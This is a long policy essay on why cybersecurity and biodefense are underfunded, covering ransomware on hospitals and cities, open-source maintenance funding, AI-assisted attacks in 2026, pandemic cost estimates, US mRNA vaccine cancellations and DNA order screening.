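In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. A year later, the trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed. The hospitals and their patients suffered the worst consequences, although they had no control over Synnovis's computers.

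City governments run policing, libraries, payroll and permits on systems they have bought over decades. When attackers broke into the systems of St. Paul, Minnesota, in July 2025, the city shut down much of its network and the governor called in the National Guard's cyber specialists. The city then had about 3,500 employees come in person to reset their passwords. St. Paul is a state capital with about 300,000 people, and most local governments are far smaller.

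Water utilities are often smaller still. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic security requirements in the drinking water law, and that some still used default passwords. Changing a password costs almost nothing, but someone has to be responsible for doing it. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and let water run out for about four hours. The dam's owner suspected that a weak password had let them in.

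### Who pays for open-source maintenance?

Companies rely heavily on open-source code, which is a public good. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School paper's estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open-source code. Each company would like the code to be secure but would rather another company paid for the work.

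Money reaches maintainers unevenly. Technology companies employ many of the people who work on Linux, but 60% of respondents to a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, said they were unpaid. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation had an income of about $292 million in 2024, and that the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects include the Struts component that Equifax failed to patch, had about $2.4 million. The Linux Foundation spends much of its money on events, training and other things besides maintenance.

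Two groups at the Linux Foundation specialize in security. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops tools, training and standards, and Alpha-Omega gives grants to important projects. In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave the two groups $12.5 million. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it announced another $2.5 million for them and $1.5 million for Apache.

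The Apache donation equals more than 60% of that foundation's 2024 income, so it could make a difference there, but the sums are small for open-source software as a whole. If a maintainer costs $150,000 a year, the $12.5 million grant would pay for about 83 maintainers for one year. That is about one for every eight of the 680 projects to which Anthropic alone has reported flaws. Gartner's forecast for worldwide security spending in 2026 is nearly 20,000 times the grant.

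AI companies also contribute labor and computing. Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs code, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. Anthropic's $35 million fund of usage credits is larger than the cash donations, but credits pay for searching and writing code, not for the hours maintainers spend checking whether reports are right. Curl's experience suggests those hours are the scarcer resource.

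### Who was left out of the strongest models?

The hopeful argument assumes that defenders can get tools at least as good as the attackers'. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations in April 2026, the outside partners it named were ten large American companies and the Linux Foundation. It named no hospital, city or water utility. Such organizations benefited indirectly, because Microsoft's and Apple's patches protect anyone who installs them, but none of the named partners was going to search for flaws in a tax system that a county had built for itself.

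In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an ally's access to these models is a privilege that the US government can withdraw within days.

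Countries could fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared one of these, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the best closed models. On 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20 such break-ins. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller gap.

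A foreign bank or software company limited to Kimi K3 would be seriously handicapped in searching its own code for flaws. Criminals can download the same model, and it can break into a poorly defended network at least some of the time. Zorz reports that six experts writing for the Association for Computing Machinery raised another objection to restricted access. They argued that general-purpose models keep getting stronger, so reserving the best security models for trusted users may achieve little.

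Governments can also look for some weaknesses themselves. British departments that tested frontier models on their own services found 407 weaknesses, some of them critical, according to the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate guaranteed access and pool their computing power, but they point out that basic failings still cause most break-ins. An organization that hasn't installed last year's patches would gain little from a better model.

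### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap models with hacking frameworks, which were originally written to help companies test their own defenses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

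According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools worked faster and more thoroughly, and they were cheap to run. In minutes, they could find a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The agency said good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, but only for an organization that monitors its systems.

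Japan has published more detailed numbers. This table uses the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a statistical release from the country's privacy regulator.

| 2026 | Reports of breaches by unauthorized access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
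| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's table doesn't record how attackers got in.

The number of separate break-ins may have risen less than the number of reports, because when an attacker breaks into a contractor that handles a company's data, both firms may report it. A single attack on a contractor with hundreds of clients could therefore produce hundreds of reports. But the table also misses some breaches, because it leaves out financial companies, telecommunications companies and government bodies.

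Many of the affected organizations were far from poor. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) lists Sony Life Insurance, All Nippon Airways, the owner of the Muji shops, and Kyushu University and its hospital among those that reported possible leaks in the last days of October. They had valuable data and reputations to protect. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks* reports that the government's instructions of October 9 included keeping security protection up to date and using strong passwords. That the government needed to say this suggests that some organizations with a reason to take these steps had not taken them. Others may have had good defenses and been unlucky, or relied on a supplier that failed them.

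One reason companies neglect security, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, is that those that have never suffered a serious attack see no return on the spending, so their managers reasonably prefer projects that bring in money. When attacks become cheaper, a company's risk rises immediately, but its budget may not change until the next year or the first breach. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports that experts also blamed slow decisions at Japanese organizations for letting damage spread. In Britain, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames the problem on years of "tech on the cheap".

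The NCSC's claim about prevention may make victims seem more careless than they were. Each gap may have been easy to close, but an organization with a 99.9% chance of setting up each of 500 machines and accounts correctly still has a 39% chance of leaving at least one open. The NCSC also has a professional interest in telling people that its advice works. Still, its account weakens the argument about incentives. If attackers had needed brilliant new methods, victims could have said that no reasonable effort would have saved them.

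### Could a few vendors do the work for everyone?

Optimists can reply that most organizations don't need to become good at security if they buy it from a company that is. A cloud company that runs a service on its own machines can patch it for all its customers at once. Automatic updates do something similar for phones and browsers. The older arrangement could delay repairs for weeks, as the Heartbleed flaw showed in 2014. Web servers got a simple fix quickly, but customers who had bought industrial controls or firewalls containing the same code had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their customers never got a fix.

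Attackers have noticed the same concentration. In Japan, cloud-based business services had fewer than ten breaches a month until the summer of 2026, but 52 in November, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). A November 13 attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, affected about 2,200 companies.

Those companies would not necessarily have been safer on their own. If each of 2,200 companies ran its own system and had a 5% chance of a breach per year, about 110 would suffer one each year. If they all used one vendor with a 1% chance, the average would be 22 a year, though all 2,200 would be breached together. The vendor would be the worse choice only if its risk were above 5%, which could happen if its size attracted enough extra attacks. Customers also still have to do some of the security work, because a cloud company can patch its servers but can't stop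 a customer from leaving an access key in a public file.

Governments are also trying to pool defenses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC plans a national "Cyber Shield" that would use AI agents. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reports that Japan's emergency package of November 6 includes AI and cyber rescue teams. Because rescue teams help after a break-in, they do more to make up for a shortage of staff than for missing patches.

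### Could the law make software companies pay?

Moore and Anderson (2012) argue in *Internet Security* that the law must place liability on the parties who can fix problems. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act pursues the same aim through regulation. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is located. Makers will have to design their products securely and provide free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use them, normally at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

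In the clinic example, a 10% chance of a $2 million fine would be enough to make the company fix the flaw. The clinics wouldn't need to judge the product's security or agree to share the cost.

The act became law in December 2024, but most of it doesn't apply yet. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The duties to build secure products and supply updates begin on December 11, 2027. Even then, they won't cover products already on the market unless the maker substantially changes them. The act will therefore do little to secure the old software that makes an organization trailing-edge, and it doesn't require users such as clinics to install updates.

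The act does not cover volunteers who publish code without selling it. Nonprofit foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must report it to the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. Maintainers could therefore receive fixes from the companies that profit from their work, along with more reports to read.

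A separate EU directive, which member countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software, including harm caused by missing security updates. Only individuals can claim, so a clinic could not use it, though a patient might be able to. The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and the water industry sued.

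American cities and counties have instead relied on federal help, which has shrunk. A 2021 law provided $1 billion in cybersecurity grants for state and local governments over four years. The final year's grants, for fiscal 2025, totaled about $92 million, or roughly $1,000 for each of the country's 90,000 or so local governments. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025. That September, it also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given thousands of local governments free warnings and monitoring. The center now charges membership fees, so even towns that can't afford their own security staff have to pay for the warnings.

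## Why is biodefense funded less than its benefits would justify?

A clinic that leaves its software unpatched risks its own money as well as harm to its patients, and it can install the patch. People who might pay for biodefense usually receive a much smaller share of the benefit, and they have to pay years ahead for protection against a disease that may never appear.

### Why buyers pay for only part of the benefit

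Suppose a woman has a 3% chance of catching a disease that would cost her $1,000 in lost wages and suffering. A vaccine that works perfectly is worth $30 to her. If each infected person gives the disease to two others who would not otherwise have caught it, her vaccination also prevents an average of 0.06 cases among other people, which is worth $60 to them. The manufacturer can charge her at most $30, and it can't charge the other people for the protection they receive from her vaccination.

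Drug companies may also earn more by treating a disease than by preventing it, partly because customers differ in how much risk they face, as Glennerster, Che and colleagues point out in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*. For example, 1,000 people might each be willing to pay $10,000 to cure a disease. If 900 of them have a 1% chance of catching it, they would each pay $100 for a vaccine, while the other 100 have a 9% chance and would each pay $900. A company that has to set a single price can take in at most $100,000 from the vaccine, by charging everyone $100. If it sells a cure instead, 18 people on average fall ill and pay $180,000 in total.

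An early warning is even harder to sell. Suppose a surveillance laboratory costs $20 million a year and reduces the world's expected losses from pandemics by $700 million. A country that bears 1% of those losses gains only $7 million, so it saves money by not building the laboratory. Reporting an outbreak can also hurt the country that reports it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many governments banned flights from the region within days.

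A vaccine against a threat that may never come has no ordinary market. The company has to pay for development first, and most vaccines fail. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites a 70% failure rate in clinical trials. Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to develop, has a 30% chance of working, and protects against a disease with a 20% chance of spreading while the vaccine is still useful. If the vaccine works and the disease spreads, the company makes $20 on each of 200 million courses. Its expected return is 0.3 × 0.2 × $4 billion, or $240 million, which doesn't cover the development cost. If each course were worth $500 to society, the expected benefit would be $6 billion, or 12 times the development cost.

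### Price and value during COVID-19

Even after COVID-19 arrived and vaccines were sure to have customers, manufacturers earned far less than their work was worth.

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated the value of vaccine manufacturing capacity from how much sooner more capacity would bring widespread vaccination. They assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output alone. They valued the capacity they estimated was in place in early 2021, enough for 3 billion courses a year, at $17.4 trillion, or more than $5,800 per course of annual capacity.

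That average is a poor guide to whether to build another factory, because the first billion courses do far more good than the fourth. Another billion courses of yearly capacity would have been worth $989 per course of capacity if production had started in April 2021, and $576 if it had started in July. Governments were paying between $6 and $40 a course. Even if each unit of new capacity had produced two courses that sold for $40 each, the manufacturer would have taken in only $80, compared with a benefit to the world of at least $576.

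Vaccine makers decide how fast to produce, but a fixed price per course doesn't reward speed. A company with an order for 100 million courses at $20 each receives $2 billion whether it delivers in six months or in 18. It can save money by building a smaller factory and taking longer, while people in the countries supplied last keep falling ill. A low price isn't a problem in itself, since bakers bake enough bread even though a hungry person would pay much more for it.

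### When a government is almost the only buyer

A government can solve part of this problem because it can tax everyone who benefits, but the manufacturer then depends on a single customer. A security company that loses a contract with a bank still has its other clients, while a company that makes a smallpox treatment may have no other buyer if the government stops purchasing it.

The customer's bargaining position also improves once the company has invested. Suppose a factory costs $300 million to build and each course then costs $5 to make. Once the factory is built, the company would rather sell at $6 than not sell, so a government could refuse to cover the $300 million. A company that expects this will ask for money in advance or not build. In a pandemic, voters also object to drug companies making large profits. Glennerster, Che and colleagues call the resulting limit on prices a government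 "failure", in addition to the market's failure.

The government, as the customer, can also cancel a project before it is finished. If a project takes eight years and has a 10% chance of being canceled each year, it has a 43% chance of reaching the end. The company would need to earn about 2.3 times as much from the projects that aren't canceled to be as willing to invest as it would be with a reliable customer.

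### What pandemics cost in an average year

In the best-known estimate, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan put the expected worldwide loss from future pandemics at $712 billion a year.

The economists started with records that Marani and colleagues had collected of 476 significant epidemics since 1600, of which 271 had usable figures for deaths and duration. The economists used this long record to estimate how likely an epidemic is to be large once it has started. They estimated how often epidemics start from only the latest 20 years of the data, since antibiotics and better hospitals have changed the odds. Seven of those years had a detectable epidemic. These estimates imply about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. The economists also assumed that no pandemic would kill people at a higher rate than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu.

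They then added up the damage. They valued each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average based on how people trade money against small risks of dying. They estimated lost output from five past epidemics, including the 1918 flu and COVID-19, and assumed that lost schooling rises in proportion to lost output. Deaths account for 73% of the total, lost output for 16% and lost schooling for 11%.

The $712 billion is a constant yearly payment with the same present value as a stream of losses that grows with incomes. With growth of 1.6% a year and a discount rate of 4%, the payment is 0.04/(0.04 − 0.016), or 1.67, times the first year's loss. The expected loss at 2021 incomes is therefore about $427 billion.

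The economists also estimated the cost of reducing these losses. For $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards, the world could keep enough spare factories and supplies to vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new virus appearing. This would be about seven months sooner than if governments waited for the pandemic before investing. The expected gain is $504 billion after costs, counting only the next pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19.

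Glennerster and colleagues seem generous in assuming that the spare factories will earn back 70% of their cost by making routine vaccines between pandemics. The plan calls for capacity of 24 billion courses a year, about three for every person on Earth, and routine vaccination requires far less. Without any of that income, the program's expected cost would rise from $50 billion to about $150 billion, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures. The expected gain would still be around $400 billion.

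### How much depends on the assumed frequency?

Severe pandemics are so rare that nobody can measure their frequency well. The table shows how the results change when the economists vary the assumed frequency and other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption (billions of dollars) | Expected loss per year | Gain from the vaccine program |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 712 | 504 |
| Pandemics half as likely | 356 | 293 |
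| Pandemics twice as likely | 1,165 | 749 |
| Each life valued at $1 million | 592 | 399 |
| No upper limit on severity short of extinction | 1,486 | 1,255 |
| Discount rate of 2% | 2,136 | 1,045 |

The size of the loss depends heavily on these choices, but the case for the program does not. The spare factories would lose money for society only if pandemics were at least 20 times rarer than in the baseline, with one as bad as COVID-19 about every 2,100 years instead of every 105. The output and schooling the program protects would justify it even if the lives it saves were given no value.

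At 2021 incomes, the baseline implies about 240,000 deaths from pandemics in an average year, and other researchers mostly expect more. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite one estimate of 720,000 a year from influenza alone, and another, by Madhav and colleagues, of 2.5 million from respiratory diseases. Part of the difference arises because the baseline uses a 20-year period that was unusually quiet and ended before COVID-19. Replacing one of its quiet years with an epidemic year would raise the expected loss by about a seventh.

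None of these estimates includes the risk that AI helps someone cause a pandemic deliberately. By the economists' figures, COVID-19 cost roughly $51 trillion in deaths, lost output and lost schooling. Nobody knows how likely an attack that bad is, but a one-in-a-thousand chance each year would add about $51 billion to the expected yearly loss, several times what the United States spends on civilian biodefense.

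### Why governments don't buy it anyway

Economists would first suspect free riding. A country that builds vaccine factories before a pandemic competes less for supplies during it, which leaves more for everyone else, and it can export doses once its own people are vaccinated. Each government would therefore like the others to build first.

Free riding can't be the whole explanation, because the largest countries would gain by acting alone. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan calculate that a US-only program would bring Americans an expected gain of $61 billion, or $183 each. If costs scale with population, it would cost about $2.5 billion up front and $200 million a year. Brazil would gain $15 billion from its own program. The economists conclude that it would make no sense for every country to wait, yet no country has built reserves on this scale.

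Politicians' short terms in office probably explain much of the rest. If the chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is 1% each year, a US president has a 96% chance of completing a four-year term without one. The spending is immediate, and voters rarely give politicians credit for preventing an epidemic. After a disaster, the same voters want to know why the government wasn't ready, and funding becomes easy to get.

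For example, the main federal grant for preparing state and local health departments for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax letters, to about $675 million in 2019. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government's emergency vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, alone spent $18 billion. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) reports that the preparedness grant was $735 million in fiscal year 2024. Prices had risen by about 74% since 2002, so the grant bought less than half of what it had bought then. It also bought less than in 2019, because prices had risen by more than a fifth since that year and the grant by only 9%.

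Emergency money also buys less, because governments all want the same glass vials and trained technicians at once and prices jump. In the economists' model, the world has to spend $53 billion once the next pandemic starts if it has waited, but only $22 billion if it already has spare factories. Much of the capacity that governments build in a hurry then disappears. At the peak, manufacturers made 580 million doses a month of mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions from which the body makes a harmless piece of the virus. Even at that rate, giving two doses each to 70% of the world would have taken more than a year and a half, yet companies began to close or convert the production lines when demand fell.

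In another sign of US neglect of biodefense, managers at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a major funder of research on dangerous pathogens, told staff to remove the terms "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

### The cancellation of mRNA vaccine projects

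On August 5, 2025, HHS, the US health department, announced that BARDA would wind down its development of mRNA vaccines, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. BARDA ended contracts with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from several other contracts, and rejected or canceled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. It also told the firm that manages its venture investments to stop buying shares in mRNA businesses. A few contracts in their final stages could finish, and mRNA work elsewhere in the department continued.

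Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to "safer, broader" vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. The department gave whole-virus vaccines, an older type, as an example. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) also reports that anti-vaccine activists had been pressing him for months.

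His scientific complaint has some merit. A vaccine that prevents illness but not transmission can't stop an outbreak through herd immunity, and Glennerster, Che and colleagues list nasal vaccines as a research priority partly because they might protect the airways better. But most of the expected cost of a pandemic comes from deaths, and a vaccine can prevent many deaths without preventing infection. Factories using older methods also take longer to switch from a failed vaccine to a successful one. In the economists' model, the switch takes two months for mRNA vaccines and six months for other types.

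The model also gives a rough estimate of what a country loses by dropping one type of vaccine. In the model, there is a 50% chance that both mRNA and other vaccines work against the next virus, a 15% chance that only mRNA works, and a 15% chance that only the others do. The chance of having a working vaccine is therefore 80% with both types available and 65% without mRNA. These probabilities are assumptions, and BARDA's decision didn't end mRNA research worldwide, so the actual loss is probably smaller.

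Jerome Adams, surgeon general in Trump's first term, said he had tried not to be alarmist but that the move "is going to cost lives" (BioPharm International, 2025). In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Syra Madad called it a dangerous reversal that put millions of lives at risk. Whether they are right depends on which virus comes next and whether other funders step in.

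In July 2024, as more Americans were catching bird flu, HHS awarded the drug company Moderna $176 million to develop an mRNA vaccine against it. In January 2025, HHS awarded Moderna another $590 million for late-stage work on this and other pandemic vaccines, but it canceled that award a few months later, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines*. Moderna announced the cancellation along with encouraging early trial results for the bird flu vaccine.

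In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccines, promised up to $54.3 million for the final trial. In return, CEPI (2025) said, Moderna will reserve 20% of its manufacturing capacity for this vaccine to supply poorer countries if there is a flu pandemic. The most important trial therefore went ahead, but nobody replaced most of the lost money. CEPI's promised sum is about 9% of the canceled award, although that award covered more than one vaccine.

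In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, also said the company would not invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because it could not earn a return without the US market, according to Bloomberg Government's *Moderna Curbing Investment in Vaccine Trials Due to US Backlash* (2026). He blamed regulatory delays and a lack of support from health officials. Moderna's research spending had already fallen by 31% in 2025, but the company attributed that mainly to large trials ending, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moderna R&D spend shrunk 31% in 2025 amid major pipeline reorg*.

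Bancel was talking about the ordinary market as well as BARDA, and the government has much power over both. It approves vaccines and advises people on which ones to get. Early in 2026, the Food and Drug Administration refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu. By June it had taken up the application, and its staff were pointing out gaps in the data, according to *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026). A federal advisory panel then backed the vaccine, CIDRAP reported. Sales of a seasonal vaccine matter for biodefense because they keep factories running and trained staff employed between pandemics, at no cost to BARDA.

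A company deciding whether to start an eight-year project will look at these cancellations rather than at BARDA's budget, which hardly changed.

### Private owners who have a reason to pay

Some biodefense resembles cybersecurity in that somebody owns the thing at risk. The closest match is a poultry farmer, who owns the birds, controls who enters the barn and loses income if a virus gets in. Disinfecting boots and keeping out wild birds can therefore pay for themselves.

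Employers and building owners can gain from preventing ordinary illnesses. Suppose cleaning the air in an office costs $20,000 a year and prevents 100 sick days, each worth $300 to the employer. The employer saves $30,000 and also gets some protection against a pandemic. Because colds and flu come every winter, the employer doesn't have to wait for a rare threat to see a benefit.

| Private owner | Reason to pay | What the owner has little reason to cover |
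|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Outbreaks close wards and keep staff at home | Beds and staff that stand idle in normal years |
| Employer | Fewer sick days | Infections that staff take home |
| Building owner | Tenants may pay more for clean air | Infections that visitors carry elsewhere |
| Livestock producer | Disease kills animals or lowers their value | Risks to workers, neighbors and the public |

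Even a farmer's incentive to detect disease has limits. Bird flu usually makes dairy cows ill without killing them, and a positive test can stop a farmer from moving animals. Many American dairy farmers were therefore reluctant to test their herds in 2024, although health officials badly wanted the results. Hospitals likewise test patients to treat them, and gain little from sequencing their viruses to help other countries.

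Insurance sometimes pushes companies to improve their computer security, but it does less to encourage biodefense. Insurers commonly exclude pandemics from policies that cover lost business, because a pandemic hits all their customers at once. A restaurant would therefore get no discount for cleaning its air.

Together, these owners could stop some outbreaks and slow others. Suppose 30% of infections happen in buildings whose owners have a reason to clean the air, and doing so prevents half of them. Each case would then infect 15% fewer people. A disease spreading slowly, at 1.1 new infections per case, would drop to 0.94 and die out. One spreading at 3 per case would drop to 2.55 and still grow fast, but the slower spread would leave more time for a vaccine. The owners' spending wouldn't pay for the vaccine, the spare factory or the laboratory that detected the outbreak.

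A RAND study of civilian biodefense includes an even harder case, in which a pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment. Clean buildings would then matter a great deal, but so would clean homes, buses and schools, whose owners can't easily recover the cost of keeping them clean. The study recommends that both governments and civil society prepare.

### What defenders' resources can buy

If attacks were expensive, underfunding might not matter much. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organization RAND compared offense and defense in biology in August 2025 and concluded that attackers currently have a distinct advantage. Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes the five differences they identified. Four favor the attacker:

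- Pathogens spread faster than defenders can produce and distribute treatments, as Amodei also argues.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions, year after year.
- An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a variant, and choose the time and place.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while one failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.

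The fifth favors defenders, who have better access to tools and knowledge. They also have better laboratories and can work openly, while attackers have to hide. The RAND team expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to get.

That supports the optimists' premise about tools and spending, at least for now. But the difference in costs may be larger than the difference in budgets. If an attack costs $500,000 and the defense against it costs $5 billion, defenders need 10,000 times the attacker's money. Even by the most generous estimate above, American biodefense has only 800 times as much money as would-be attackers.

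This comparison exaggerates the attackers' advantage. The same laboratories and factories also protect against natural pandemics and many different attacks, so charging their whole cost to one attack is misleading. Attackers who make a pathogen may still fail to use it successfully, and Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily without carrying out a successful biological attack. A failed attempt can also lead the police to the attackers.

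### Would it be better to spend the money differently?

Nabi, a physician who writes on national security, thinks the main problem is where the money goes. He counts about $20 billion of federal spending on pandemic preparedness in fiscal year 2024, a much broader category than biodefense proper. He argues that most of it prepares the country for natural diseases. The CDC spends over $500 million on tracking the genetics of pathogens, but the system looks for variants of known pathogens and could miss one that an attacker designed with AI. Hardly any federal money goes to monitoring orders for DNA or purchases of unusual laboratory equipment, or to working out who was behind an attack.

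His best example is the federal center that tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities, which faced a proposed 35% budget cut for 2026. He cites a recommendation of at least $8 million to $10 million a year for this kind of government AI safety work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also says the country has "woefully underinvested" in such testing. Even $10 million is 0.05% of Nabi's $20 billion, so Congress could provide it without noticeably weakening anything else.

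Small sums can evidently do a lot in biodefense. Fixing the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, for example, is much more like patching any other program than building a vaccine factory. In 2025, researchers used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins and found that this software missed many of the new versions. Nabi reports that it caught 97% of them after an update.

Nabi is less convincing when he treats spending on natural pandemics as a distraction, since much of it would also help after an attack. He himself notes that current AI tools can't design a pandemic pathogen from scratch. If an attacker has to start from a known virus, existing surveillance has a fair chance of recognizing the result.

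Governments sometimes waste preparedness money. Before COVID-19, the US government had paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep vaccine capacity in reserve. When the pandemic came, the company contaminated doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and failed to deliver as planned. Glennerster and colleagues suggest encouraging owners of reserve factories to make other vaccines in them, which would reveal problems before an emergency.

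The same economists' figures also show why better management alone wouldn't be enough. Spending $30 billion on spare vaccine capacity would bring an expected net gain of $303 billion. Doubling the spending to $60 billion would add $201 billion to that gain, and raising it to $113 billion would add about $201 billion more.

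## Who would run AI defensive tools in biology?

In 2026 the leading AI companies began offering their biology models to people who work on biodefense, sometimes for free. Most of the recipients they have named design drugs, write software or work for national agencies and laboratories. Once an outbreak starts, much of the work falls to state and local health departments, many of which would struggle to connect a research model to their systems.

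The table shows who does each job in the United States today.

| Task | Who does it now | What AI adds | Who pays | Who has authority to act | What stays physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | DNA suppliers | Spots dangerous sequences that match nothing on a list | Suppliers | The supplier can refuse; the FBI can investigate | Making and shipping DNA, visiting a suspicious customer |
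| Biosurveillance | Utilities, hospitals, laboratories, health departments, the CDC | Finds odd patterns in large amounts of data | Mostly the federal government | State and local health officials | Collecting and testing samples |
| Forecasting | The CDC and university teams | Writes and compares models faster | Mostly the federal government | Officials, who may ignore the forecast | Testing the patients whose cases feed the model |
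| Countermeasure design | Companies, universities, national laboratories | Produces better candidates sooner | Investors, BARDA, NIH, charities | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Laboratory tests, trials, manufacturing |
| Response | Health departments and hospitals | Cuts paperwork and speeds up analysis | Federal grants, state and local taxes | State and local officials; the CDC at borders and between states | Interviews, swabs, treatment, vaccination |

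### How DNA suppliers screen orders

A scientist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. A careful supplier first uses software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and has staff confirm that the customer works at a real institution and has a plausible use for the DNA.

When the software finds a match, a biologist has to look at it, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. The biologist may ask the customer for an explanation and then approve or refuse the order. US government guidance asks suppliers to contact the FBI about suspicious orders. The supplier can't search the customer's laboratory, and the FBI may never hear of the order unless the supplier reports it.

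Some suppliers compare orders with a database and others don't, according to mHealthSpot's *OpenAI and Anthropic join push to block AI-assisted bioweapons development*. The 2025 test with AI-redesigned proteins showed that screening software can also miss a dangerous protein whose sequence is unfamiliar. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops screening software, is trying to judge sequences by what they would do rather than what they resemble.

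Google DeepMind is adapting SynthID, its invisible watermark for AI-generated content, so that suppliers could recognize risky sequences that came from an AI model, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Suppliers would still need the other checks, because an attacker could use a model that doesn't add a watermark.

AI could also make screening cheaper. If a supplier receives 20,000 orders a month, its software flags 2% of them, and a biologist spends half an hour on each flag, the reviews take 200 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job. A model that could safely clear three-quarters of the flags would cut that to 50 hours. Suppliers that already screen would pay for such a tool. It would do less to persuade other suppliers to start screening, because most of the people screening protects are not their customers.

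A DNA supplier is in much the same position as a company defending its own network. It runs the ordering system, can update the software overnight and can refuse an order without asking anyone. But a customer can split a sequence among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Competing suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their orders secret, so someone outside the companies would have to compare the orders to detect a split sequence.

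### Detection and forecasting

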